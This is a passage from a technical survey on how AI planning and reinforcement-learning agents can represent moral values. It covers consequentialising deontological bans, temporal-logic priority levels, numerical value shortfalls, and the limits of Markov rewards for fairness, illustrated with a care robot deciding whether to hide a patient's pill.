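Philosophers have turned this kind of redescription into a general method called *consequentialising*. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) describes the method as taking whatever a theory considers relevant to whether an act is right and using it to rank outcomes, aiming to give the same verdicts as the original theory. Portmore argues that this works for any plausible theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to say that an act's outcome includes everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself.

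The method works well for the pill if we add to the state whether the patient had a say, which splits Swallowed into Accepted and Hidden. We can then model autonomy as a preference for Accepted over Hidden. We could also label each state with the action that led to it, though a value that depends on earlier events would require recording more than the last action. Recording whether the patient had a say is better than recording the action "hide", because it also covers a robot that dissolves the pill in a drink.

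A ban on lying causes more trouble if it forbids telling a lie even to prevent five others. Suppose Ann can prevent Ben from telling five lies by telling one herself. Let (a, b) be the outcome in which Ann tells a lies and Ben tells b. Ann must not lie, so the ranking needs (0, 5) ≻ (1, 0). The ban applies to Ben too, so if their positions were reversed, it would need (5, 0) ≻ (0, 1). Now add the modest assumption that five lies by one person are no better than one lie by the same person. We get

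(0, 5) ≻ (1, 0) ≽ (5, 0) ≻ (0, 1) ≽ (0, 5)

which makes (0, 5) better than itself. Ann and Ben therefore can't share a ranking that reproduces the ban.

Emet makes a similar argument about killing in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* and concludes that the ranking must be relative to the agent. From John's point of view, it is worse for John to kill one person than for George to kill two, while from George's point of view, George's two killings are worse. Agent-relative rankings are easy to model because Prf already takes the agent as an input, but they mean that two people equally committed to honesty may rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

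One rationale for such rankings, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Pettit argues that if Ann believes anyone in her position ought to tell the truth, she seems to have a reason to want people in general to tell it, and her own lie may be the best way to achieve that. To avoid this conclusion, she has to say that the rightness of Ben's honesty is a reason for Ben but not for her. Pettit considers this a substantial drawback, though not necessarily a decisive one.

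Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral, so the ranking need not always refer to the agent. Ann and Ben can share a ranking if we reject the modest assumption and hold that one lie told to prevent lies is worse than five ordinary lies. We would then have to explain why a good motive should make a lie so much worse.

Referring to the agent may not be enough, either. Suppose Ann can tell a lie today that will prevent her from telling five next week. All the lies are now her own, so a ranking that counts her lies favours lying today. If the ban forbids this too, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the agent. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), describes the whole method as one that allows value to be relative to both. (There is a way to avoid the dependence on time. Because a lie can only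 prevent later lies, a fixed ranking on which any earlier lie is worse than any number of later ones also reproduces the ban. But hardly anyone believes that lies are worse on Monday than on Tuesday.)

### Moral views that resist the translation

If an outcome can include everything that happens, and the ranking can vary with the agent and the time, it may seem that any moral view can be translated. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some cannot. Brown represents a moral view as a function R. For an agent i who can choose among a finite set A of possible worlds, Rᵢ(A) is the set of worlds that i may choose. The view is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking such that the permitted worlds are always those at least as good as every alternative. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

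- **Agent neutrality**: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A), so any two agents with the same options have the same permissions.
- **No moral dilemmas**: Rᵢ(A) is never empty.
- **Dominance**: if x is permitted and y is forbidden in one set of options, then y is forbidden in every set that contains x.

The ban on lying violates agent neutrality. A view with several absolute prohibitions violates the second condition if someone can face a situation where every option breaks one of them.

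Brown's example of a violation of dominance is a view that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one. If the options have well-being of 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is permitted and 80 is not. If an option with well-being of 60 replaces the one with 120, the cut-off drops to 80, and 100 and 80 are both permitted, although neither has changed. The diner's manners violate dominance for the same reason if we describe the outcomes only as "an apple" and "no apple". A fixed minimum standard, like the thresholds of Wyner and colleagues, satisfies dominance but leads to a dilemma whenever every option falls short.

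The usual way to handle agent-relative views is to rank pairs of a world and an agent. Brown replies that such a ranking is never unique. Ann only chooses between worlds from her own standpoint, so we can change how pairs containing Ann rank against pairs containing Ben without affecting what anyone may do. So there is no single "good" that everyone ought to maximise. This matters for the definition of consequentialism, but much less for someone building an agent, because the agent only needs one ranking that leads to the right choices.

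The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two answers to the problem of dilemmas. James Dreier considers moral views that include dilemmas implausible, so he sees no need to translate them. Martin Peterson allows a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Every option is then worse than some other, so every option is wrong. But such a ranking isn't transitive, so an agent that follows it could cycle endlessly.

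Brown argues that when a ranking has gaps, we should permit any option that no alternative beats. Suppose Hidden and Refused are the only options and neither is at least as good as the other. Neither is then a best option in Brown's original sense, which could represent a dilemma, but this rule permits both and so removes it. Sen's work supports a rule of this kind, since people often have to choose before they have finished judging. The carers, for example, have to act before lunch ends, even if they haven't settled how autonomy compares with safety.

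Some disagreements with Brown are about what counts as consequentialism. Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism permits a person with a severe headache to give their last aspirin to a stranger with a mild one. It ranks outcomes twice, once by everyone's well-being and once by the well-being of everyone except the agent. Brown lists the theory among those that can't be translated into consequentialist terms, because it violates dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies it as consequentialist, because it forbids an act only if some alternative has a better outcome on both rankings.

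### Same verdicts, different reasons

A translation can also give the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who held that breaking a promise is bad only because it is wrong. If so, its badness can't explain why it is wrong. Emet and Christopher Howard raise a related objection. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The reason not to kill seems to be the value of the person you would kill, but the translated theory seems to appeal to your preference not to be the one who kills. Defenders of the translation reply that this preference can come from a duty to respect that person.

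Some philosophers translate theories for purely practical reasons and don't need to settle this dispute. Seth Lazar does it to apply decision theory to a deontological view when the outcomes are uncertain. A designer of a care robot could do the same by adding a large penalty to every state in which the robot has hidden a pill. The robot could then weigh a small chance of deceiving a patient against a large chance that the patient misses a dose. But suppose a patient asks the staff to mix all future pills into yoghurt because swallowing them whole is unpleasant. The penalty still applies, even though the patient made the decision, and the designer has to go back to the reason for the penalty to see that it shouldn't.

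## How can whole plans be ranked by the values they serve?

A plan's value can't always be calculated from the values its goals have in isolation, because the value of achieving a goal can depend on what comes before it. The simplest way to rank plans, adding up the separate values of the goals each one achieves, can therefore go wrong. The philosopher John Pollock gives an example in *Evaluative Cognition*. An agent wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers one if the agent eats a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle and then the ice cream achieves the goal, but the plan is poor because ice cream is much less enjoyable right after a pickle.

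Plans also have side effects and interact with the agent's other plans. For example, a care robot might plan to hide a pill in the soup at noon and also plan to offer the same dose at one o'clock. Either plan may be fine alone, but together they lead to an overdose. Pollock therefore evaluates all of an agent's plans as one package and compares the expected value of changing the package with that of keeping it unchanged.

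Goals are useful even to an agent that judges plans by everything they lead to, because it can't examine every possible plan. Pollock calculates that if only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world mattered, there would still be 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, states to consider, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. An agent with goals can limit its search to plans that achieve something it values. Such a plan is probably worth having unless its drawbacks are too great.

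Pollock uses similar arithmetic to argue that an agent can't store its values as a ranking. Positions in a ranking can't be added up, so the ranking would have to list every combination of things that matter. If the agent stores numbers instead, it can add them, so it needs only one for each thing and a few corrections for combinations like ice cream after a pickle. If 150 things matter, Pollock estimates that the agent needs about 300 numbers, while a ranking would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries. This is a good reason to store numbers, but comparisons can still determine what the numbers mean. A huge ranking can also be described briefly by writing down a few conditions on histories and deriving the ranking from them.

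### Preferences as conditions on two histories

In *A General Framework for Expressing Preferences in Causal Reasoning and Planning*, Schaub, Delgrande and Tompits write a preference as a formula about two histories, H and H′. If the formula is true of the pair, H′ is at least as preferred as H. For example, the formula

"f is true at some time in H′ and at no time in H"

expresses a preference for histories in which f happens. Here f can be a fact or an action, so the same language covers values that concern states and values that concern acts.

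Their main example is a monkey that has to eat a full meal. It prefers soup to grubs as an appetizer (a *choice preference*) and prefers to have the appetizer before the main course (a *temporal preference*). If it has soup, it would like a spoon beforehand or, failing that, as soon as possible afterwards. The monkey ends up fed in any case, so these preferences concern only how the meal proceeds.

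A formula of this kind doesn't have to produce an ordering, because nothing guarantees that the resulting relation is transitive. There is also the problem of combining several preferences. Suppose the monkey has three wishes. One history fulfils the first and third, another fulfils only the second, and a last one fulfils only the third. If we count wishes, the first history wins. If we prefer a history only when it fulfils everything the other does and more, the first two histories are both unbeaten, because neither fulfils all the wishes that the other does. (The formal definition in the paper counts the histories that a history beats, not the wishes it fulfils. By that count the first two histories tie, although the paper names only the first as preferred.)

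Schaub and colleagues also describe a matching rule for choice preferences. H′ is at least as good as H if, for each item only H has, there is an item only H′ has that is at least as good. They show with an abstract example that this rule isn't transitive. To make their example concrete, suppose soup and salad are equally good, and bread is less good than either. Soup with bread then ties with salad, and salad ties with soup, but soup with bread is strictly better than soup alone. Schaub and colleagues restore transitivity by adding every comparison that a chain of other comparisons implies. All three lunches then tie, so adding bread to the soup no longer makes it a better lunch.

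### Values as formulas about time

Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how things change over a sequence of states. Its formulas combine basic facts with "not", "and" and these temporal operators:

- **Next φ**: φ is true one step later.
- **φ until ψ**: ψ is true at some point, and φ is true at every step before that.
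- **Eventually φ**: φ is true at some point.
- **Always φ**: φ is true at every point.

For example, "humans must not be harmed" becomes "always not harmed", and a duty to walk the dog becomes an eventually-formula. (The paper defines "always φ" as ¬(⊤ U φ), where U is "until" and ⊤ is true in every state. That formula means "never φ". The correct definition is ¬(⊤ U ¬φ).)

A state is a set of true facts, as in STRIPS. For every action and every fact, the modeller specifies when the action makes the fact true and when it makes it false. Actions have no random effects, so following a plan from a given starting state produces exactly one history. The plan satisfies a value if the value's formula is true of that history.

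Let's apply this to the home-care robot, with a patient who refuses every offer of the pill. The robot has three values:

- **Safety**: eventually, the patient has swallowed the pill.
- **Respect**: always, if the patient has refused, then from that point on the robot never hides the pill.
- **Asking**: the patient has not swallowed the pill until the robot has asked.

The last two are different parts of autonomy. The robot can hide the pill straight away, offer it and then hide it, or offer it and accept the refusal.

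| | Hide | Offer, then hide | Offer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | yes | yes | no |
| Respect | yes | no | yes |
| Asking | no | yes | yes |

Each plan satisfies two of the values, but none satisfies all of them. This patient swallows the pill only if the robot hides it, and the robot must hide it either before asking or after a refusal. The longer version of *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* calls a situation like this a *moral conflict*.

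Grandi and colleagues resolve such conflicts by sorting the values into priority levels Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with the most important values in Ω₁. A lower level matters only if all the levels above it fail to separate two plans. Suppose a carer puts safety first, respect second and asking third. "Offer only" comes last because it fails on safety. The other two plans tie on safety, and "hide" wins on respect, so the ranking is

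hide ≻ offer, then hide ≻ offer only.

A carer who moves safety to the bottom gets

offer only ≻ hide ≻ offer, then hide.

Both carers rank "offer, then hide" below "hide", although both plans end in Hidden. The formula for respect makes the difference.

### A missing strict inclusion

The exact definition needs some care. Write Sat(Ωₖ, π) for the set of values at level k that plan π satisfies. In the short version of the paper, which Grandi and colleagues presented at a workshop in July 2022, plan π₂ is at least as good as π₁ if and only if there is a level k such that

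Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) ⊆ Sat(Ωₖ, π₂), and the two plans satisfy the same values at every level above k.

Because ⊆ allows the two sets to be equal, the lower levels never affect the ranking. If the plans satisfy the same values at the top level, they tie, because the condition holds in both directions at k = 1, with no level above it to check. If they satisfy different values there, no lower level can meet the second part of the condition. "Hide" and "offer, then hide" would tie for the first carer, because both satisfy safety.

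The longer version has the definition that the method needs. Plan π₂ is at least as good as π₁ if and only if one of the following holds:

1. The two plans satisfy the same values at every level.
2. At the first level k where they differ, Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) ⊂ Sat(Ωₖ, π₂), where ⊂ excludes equality.

This relation is transitive, but it can leave some plans incomparable. Suppose the first carer puts respect and asking on the same level. "Hide" satisfies only respect at that level, and "offer, then hide" satisfies only asking. Neither set contains the other, so we can't compare the two plans, and no value on a lower level can change that. In their 2023 follow-up, Grandi and colleagues consider such incomparability useful for ethical dilemmas, but the robot still has to act. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that rulebooks, which rank the rules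 for a moving vehicle or robot without comparing all of them, can also leave several incomparable solutions. The planner then needs some other way to select one.

Counting the satisfied values at each level closes the gaps, and the longer version also defines this variant. *Formal Raising* (2026) uses a similar rule for single actions. It counts the properties each action violates at each priority level, starting with the highest, and ranks the action with fewer violations higher at the first level where the counts differ. The modeller doesn't have to write exceptions such as "lying is allowed when it protects life", because protecting life and telling the truth are separate properties with different priorities.

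But counts depend on how the modeller divides values into formulas. If all three of the robot's values are on one level, every plan scores 2. If we then split safety into "swallowed by one o'clock" and "swallowed by two o'clock", the two plans that hide the pill at noon score 3, and "offer only" still scores 2. The ranking changes even though we still value the same things. Under the inclusion rule, the three plans are incomparable both before and after the split.

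### Desires and the degree of morality

An agent also has desires, such as finishing its delivery on time. Grandi and colleagues write these as formulas too and insert them among the values as an extra level. The position of that level is the agent's *degree of morality*, μ. If there are m levels of values, μ ranges from 1, which puts the desires first, to m + 1, which puts them last. (The short version gives a range from 0 to m, so the desires could never come last.)

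Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It desires to reach its destination, and to do so without delay.

Far from the theatre, neither plan is dangerous. With μ = 3 the robot asks, because avoiding annoyance comes before avoiding delay. With μ = 2 it uses the horn. Near the theatre it asks in both cases. With μ = 1 it would use the horn even there, so the paper recommends allowing this robot only the degrees 2 and 3. (Under the short version's definition, asking and using the horn tie far from the theatre for both of these degrees.)

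"Degree of morality" is an odd name for this setting. The paper suggests lowering it to 2 when the robot has an urgent delivery of blood for an ongoing operation, but hurrying hardly makes the robot less moral when a patient's life may depend on it. Adding a high-priority value, such as getting blood to a patient in surgery in time, would be more natural.

### Comparing two plans and finding the best one

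A computer can easily compare two given plans. It generates both histories, checks every formula and goes through the levels. Grandi and colleagues prove that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Determining whether any other plan beats a given one is much harder. With ten actions, there are 10²⁰ plans of twenty steps. A program can go through them while keeping only two in memory, but this takes far too long. The paper proves that the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Detecting a moral conflict is also PSPACE-complete. A robot may therefore be able to show that its plan is better than the one a carer suggests without knowing whether a third plan is better than both.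 It can at least explain its choice by naming the value or set of values that separated the two plans.

Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023), in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, extend the method to several agents and let formulas refer to actions as well as facts. In their example, a childcare robot called Rob shares toys between Adam and Beth. The values, from most to least important, are:

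1. Each child has at least one toy at the end.
2. Nobody ever takes a toy from someone else.
3. Both children have the same number of toys at the end.

The second value forbids a kind of action, while the others concern the final state, and the same language can express both. If Rob has two toys, it can satisfy all the values by giving one to each child. If it has only one, its best option is to give that toy to one of the children. But if the first and third values are swapped, Rob keeps the toy, because the children are then equal in having none.

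When other agents act too, one agent's plan can lead to many histories. Grandi and colleagues define an optimistic agent, which compares plans by their best possible history, and a pessimistic agent, which compares them by their worst. Both can be left indifferent between plans. If several agents want a bin emptied, the optimist is indifferent between emptying it and doing nothing, because someone else might empty it. In the toy example, the pessimist is indifferent between all of Rob's plans, because the children could make any of them end equally badly. Grandi and colleagues therefore suggest also taking blame into account. If the bin stays full, an agent that did nothing is to blame because it could have emptied it.

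A similar problem arises when outcomes depend on chance. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses between policies, which give an action for each situation the agent may reach. It first discards any policy if another is at least as good on every moral consideration and better on at least one. It then evaluates the remaining policies by the ethical arguments against them.

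### Arguments for and against a plan

*Value-Based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) treats the choice between plans as a debate. Each action in a plan gives an argument for the plan if it promotes a value and an argument against the plan if it demotes one. Arguments for different plans attack each other, as do arguments for and against the same plan. An attack succeeds unless the attacking argument rests on a less important value than its target does.

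In their example, a robot must fetch medicine from a pharmacy, and it values safety most, then its own good condition, then privacy. One route goes through a neighbour's garden, which is bad for privacy. Another avoids the garden but crosses the road away from the crosswalk. A third avoids the garden and crosses safely but leads through water, which is bad for the robot's condition. The robot takes the third route because the argument from safety defeats the argument about getting wet.

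The most important value at stake decides the choice, as it does with priority levels, and the arguments also provide an explanation. But the method doesn't account for how often or how much a plan promotes a value. It also provides no argument for a route that affects none of the robot's values, so the robot can never choose such a route, even if every other route does some harm.

### Choosing a meal by its shortfalls

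*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) measures how well a plan serves each value instead of checking whether it satisfies a formula. Its example is a robot that chooses and serves a meal for an elderly person. The robot's options form a tree of goals and plans. To achieve a goal, the robot picks one of the plans below it and achieves all of that plan's subgoals. The main goal is for the user to eat, which involves choosing, preparing and consuming a meal. The choices are toast, a frozen meal, pizza from a local company and pizza from a multinational.

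Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level of satisfaction S(v), which declines over time if nothing promotes the value. Labels in the tree give the effect of each step on these levels. For example, eating pizza lowers health by 5, and walking to the local company raises it by 4. The robot chooses the plan that minimises

Σ sal(v) · (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

where sal(v) is the value's salience, or how much it matters for the current goal. For the choice of plan to make a difference, S(v) has to be the level after the plan. The formula squares each shortfall, so one large shortfall is worse than several small ones with the same total. A value that exceeds its target contributes nothing.

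In the main case, all four values have the same salience and a target of 100. Desire (how much the user wants the meal) starts at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza. The table shows the effects they give for each meal and the sum calculated from their formula with a salience of 1.

| | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum of squared shortfalls |
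|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9521.25 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11150 |

The local pizza leaves shortfalls of 53 in health, 40 in wealth and 71.5 in sustainability, so its sum of squares is 2809 + 1600 + 5112.25 = 9521.25. The frozen meal leaves shortfalls of 40, 27 and 65, which give 1600 + 729 + 4225 = 6554. By the stated formula, the robot should choose the frozen meal. The local pizza comes third and scores worse than no change, which gives 2500 + 400 + 6400 = 9300.

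Changing the saliences wouldn't make the local pizza win. The pizza is better than the frozen meal only for desire, which is already above its target, so that advantage doesn't count, and the frozen meal is better for each of the other three values. A simple misprint in the starting level of desire is also an unlikely explanation, because with the other numbers unchanged, desire would have to start below about −63 for the pizza to win. The program must have used different numbers or a different formula from the printed ones.

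Two of the other reported results fit the formula. The frozen meal wins when all values are equally important, and toast wins when wealth overrides everything else. Cranefield and colleagues also report that the multinational's pizza wins if wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter, and they attribute this to its lower cost. That pizza is cheaper than the local one, but it costs 10 and the frozen meal costs 7. Its one advantage over the frozen meal is again desire, so a greater concern for wealth can't explain the choice.

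The health effect of −3 for the local pizza is an average. The user walks to the pizza company in good weather and drives in bad weather, and the two are equally likely. The method averages the effects before squaring the shortfall, which hides risk. Suppose health is at 50 and a plan will raise or lower it by 40 with equal probability. The average effect is 0, so the plan adds 50² = 2500 to the sum, the same as no change. But the actual shortfall will be 10 or 90, and the average of their squares is 4100.

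### Degrees and bans

The numerical method can represent that a frozen meal is much healthier than toast and only slightly more expensive. A temporal formula is either true or false, and Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that come in degrees. A partial remedy is to write "swallowed by noon", "swallowed by one" and "swallowed by three" as separate formulas. A plan that meets an earlier deadline also meets the later ones, so the inclusion rule ranks plans by how prompt they are. But if all three formulas are on the top level, a delay of one minute past noon outweighs everything on the lower levels. It would be better to put "by three" at the top and "by noon" below respect and asking, so that the robot would try to be prompt but wouldn't deceive anyone to save an hour.

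A plan violates an always-formula if the condition fails at any point, so a plan in which a patient nearly chokes and then recovers violates "always not in danger". The numerical method can miss this because it adds up changes, so the fall and the recovery cancel out, as they did in Sierra and colleagues' model. But an always-formula doesn't distinguish a moment of danger from an hour of it, and once a plan has violated the formula, further violations don't lower its ranking at that level. If the blood-delivery robot can't avoid using its horn near the theatre once, using it ten times ranks no worse on its most important value. Grandi and colleagues note that an earlier model by Dennis and colleagues can track repeated violations, but only of values that the modeller can tie to single actions.

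The numerical method can't express an absolute ban. Suppose hiding the pill lowers autonomy by 30 and raises safety by 40, and both values have a target of 100 and a salience of 1:

| Autonomy before | Safety before | Sum if the robot hides the pill | Sum if it doesn't | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 900 | 400 | don't hide |
| 100 | 60 | 900 | 1600 | hide |
| 130 | 95 | 0 | 25 | hide |

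The first two rows show a trade-off that many people would accept, because the robot deceives the patient only when safety has fallen far enough. The third row is harder to defend. The patient has made so many free choices lately that autonomy is well above its target, so the robot can deceive the patient for a tiny gain in safety without causing a shortfall in autonomy. Giving autonomy a higher salience wouldn't prevent this, because salience multiplies the shortfall, which is zero. A target that autonomy can never exceed would remove the surplus, but a large enough shortfall in safety could still outweigh the deception.

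Priorities rule out such trades if we put a formula against deception alone on the top level. Grandi and colleagues chose priorities over numerical weights to guarantee that many lesser values, such as politeness, could never override safety.

A more recent numerical method deals with Pollock's pickle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, describe ValuePlanner, an agent for a simulated household with seven values adapted from Schwartz's theory. A language model proposes subgoals that serve these values, and a conventional planning program finds the actions to reach them. The score of a history is

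Σₜ w · ΔVₜ(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where w contains the weights of the seven values and ΔVₜ contains the gain in each value from action aₜ. The gain can depend on the state sₜ and on everything that has happened so far, hₜ₋₁. Reading in a dark room adds to the value of enrichment only if the agent has turned on the light, and cleaning the same table again adds less than it did the first time. The same formula could give ice cream a lower score after a pickle. It still adds up weighted gains, so a large enough gain in one value can make up for any loss in another.

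Planners can combine both approaches by treating some values as hard constraints and scoring plans on the rest. The planner first discards every plan that breaks a constraint, then picks the remaining plan with the best score. The framework of Schaub and colleagues can express part of PDDL3, a planning language that similarly distinguishes strong from soft constraints. If every plan breaks a constraint, the planner has nothing left to choose from. In *Formal Raising*, the agent rejects an action that violates a hard property only if some alternative violates none. Otherwise, it chooses an action with the fewest violations at the highest level where the counts differ.

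## Can scores on single steps stand in for a preference over plans?

ValuePlanner can score an action differently depending on everything that happened before it. Most learning agents use something simpler. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a *reward* after each step, and learns to collect as much reward as possible in total. The reward usually depends only on the current transition, and researchers call such a reward *Markov*. For an agent of this kind to serve a value, the value's ranking of histories has to come from a sum of step scores:

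G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here R(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a lower γ makes later steps count for less.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a typical example, first allows a value to be any weak order over histories. It then keeps only the orders that a sum of step scores can represent, because most models of behaviour in this setting use rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the history of rewards has had more to do with computation than with what rewards can express. Summing step scores is convenient, but it rules out an ordinary idea of fairness.

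### Two people and two days

Suppose a robot helps one of two people, A or B, on each of two days. Nothing else changes, so the world stays in the same state. AB is the history in which the robot helps A first and B second. Someone who values fairness prefers AB to AA, and BA to BB.

Let a and b be the step scores for helping A and B. Then:

- AB ≻ AA requires a + γb > a + γa, so b > a.
- BA ≻ BB requires b + γa > b + γb, so a > b.

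The two requirements can't both hold for any positive γ. If γ is 0, the second day doesn't count, and AB ties with AA. Adding the date to the state doesn't help, because the second day's scores would still have to put B above A and A above B. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a case of the same form, in which an agent passes through two states and should choose a different action in each.

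### Adding memory to the state

The better choice on the second day depends on whom the robot helped on the first, which the state doesn't record. We can fix this by adding to the state whom the robot helped last (nobody, A or B). Switching from one person to the other scores 1, and everything else, including helping anyone on the first day, scores 0. AB and BA then each total γ, while AA and BB total 0.

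This memory is enough for taking turns, but not if fairness means equal totals. After AAB, the robot should help B to even things out. After BAB, it should help A. B was the last person helped in both cases, so the same contradiction returns two days later. The robot has to remember more, and the number of memory states then depends on what it remembers:

| What the state records | 2 people, 7 days | 10 people, 7 days | 2 people, 30 days | 10 people, 30 days |
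|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who got help last | 3 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| How often each person got help | 36 | 19,448 | 496 | 847,660,528 |
| The full order of help | 255 | 11,111,111 | 2,147,483,647 | about 10³⁰ |

If the state records the full history, step scores can represent any scoring u of whole histories. Each step's score is u of the history after the step minus u of the history before it. The terms in between cancel when the scores are added, as in Sierra and colleagues' model, but the total still depends on the path because u scores the whole history and not just the last state. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this construction, as do Bowling, Martin and colleagues in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Bowling, Martin and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. An agent also never meets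 the same full history twice within a run, which makes it hard to learn from experience. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) instead scores whole histories without assuming that the score is a sum of step scores.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, show that the memory needed also depends on when we judge fairness. In their example, one plan sends 20,000 vaccine doses a month to country A for two months and then to country B for two months. Another sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. The totals are equal at the end, but a monthly check would favour the second plan. Checking every p steps requires a counter with p positions in addition to the totals.

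They also prove that a finite memory can track how well each person is doing exactly when the measure takes only finitely many values and, for each value, a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise the histories that lead to it. Totals that can grow without limit don't meet these conditions, but in practice a run ends at some point, so the agent can still store them.

In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) give older benefits less weight by multiplying a person's total by a factor such as 0.9 before adding each new benefit. With that factor, the total never exceeds ten times the largest single benefit, however long the run. At a fixed precision, the number of memory states therefore stops growing with time, although it still grows exponentially with the number of people.

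In their simulation, a program hands out two items per step among ten agents, two of whom always benefit a lot from them. With exact totals, the program learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a program without memory. Programs with fading totals kept inequality low in the longer runs too. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure of exact totals to the growing number of states. However, their learning method takes the totals as numerical inputs and doesn't look up each state separately, so the problem may have been the size of the numbers.

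Fading totals also change the value. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit loses half its weight in under seven steps, so someone the robot neglected soon loses any claim to compensation. Forgetting seems right in a case from Kumar and Yeoh, where Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. With exact totals, Bob may get everything until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. Whether an old imbalance should count depends on how it arose, which neither kind of total records.

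### Reward machines

Most of a history is irrelevant to any one value. A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reward Machines*, stores only what the reward depends on. It has a finite set of internal states, rules for which events move it between them, and a reward function for each internal state.

In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while reaching it in u₀ gives nothing. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward in either state.

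The reward is Markov over pairs of a world state and a machine state, but not over world states alone. A building with 1,000 positions and a machine with two internal states give 2,000 pairs, not counting those in which the task is over. The designer has to write only the machine's few rules, not a reward for each pair.

The memory for taking turns is a machine with the states "nobody", "A" and "B". Respect, the temporal formula from the last section, needs two states, "no refusal yet" and "refused", and hiding the pill is penalised only in the "refused" state. The two lunches that end in Hidden then get different totals.

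A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't count without limit. With 11 internal states, it can track which of two people is ahead by up to five favours, but it loses count if the lead grows beyond that.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to speed up learning. Because the program has the rules, it can take one real step and calculate the reward that step would have earned in every other machine state. Alamdari and colleagues do the same with their fairness memory. In a simulated doughnut shop with five customers, their program shared the doughnuts more fairly than one that had the same memory but learned only from what actually happened.

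Ordinary reward machines give fixed rewards, which is a problem if people rate the same help differently from day to day. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) develops another extension, using a finite and a continuous version of the office world.

### Testing whether a reward exists

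Memory takes resources, so it is useful to know whether a value can be represented without it. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of histories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, no Markov reward in a grid world makes the four policies that always move in one direction all better than every policy that changes direction.

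They also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. A history's total is a weighted sum of step scores, so each comparison between histories becomes a linear inequality in the unknown scores. A standard method called linear programming then looks for the scores that satisfy all the inequalities by the largest possible margin ε. In the two-day case, the inequalities are

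γ(b − a) ≥ ε and γ(a − b) ≥ ε.

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the margin ε can't be positive and no such reward exists. The procedure also works for policies, because a policy's expected total is also a weighted sum of step scores.

The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the problem can be huge. A complete ordering has to rank every deterministic policy, and a world with 20 states and two actions has over a million of them.

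The result also depends on what "acceptable" means. Suppose the robot should help A at least once in two days, and the state includes the date. AA, AB and BA are acceptable, and BB isn't. If all acceptable policies must score equally, no reward works, because helping A and helping B would have to earn the same reward on each day, so BB would score the same as the others. If they only have to score higher than BB, a reward of 1 for helping A and 0 for helping B works. The robot will then always help A, which is acceptable by this standard but unfair to B.

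Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

### What the axioms require of a value

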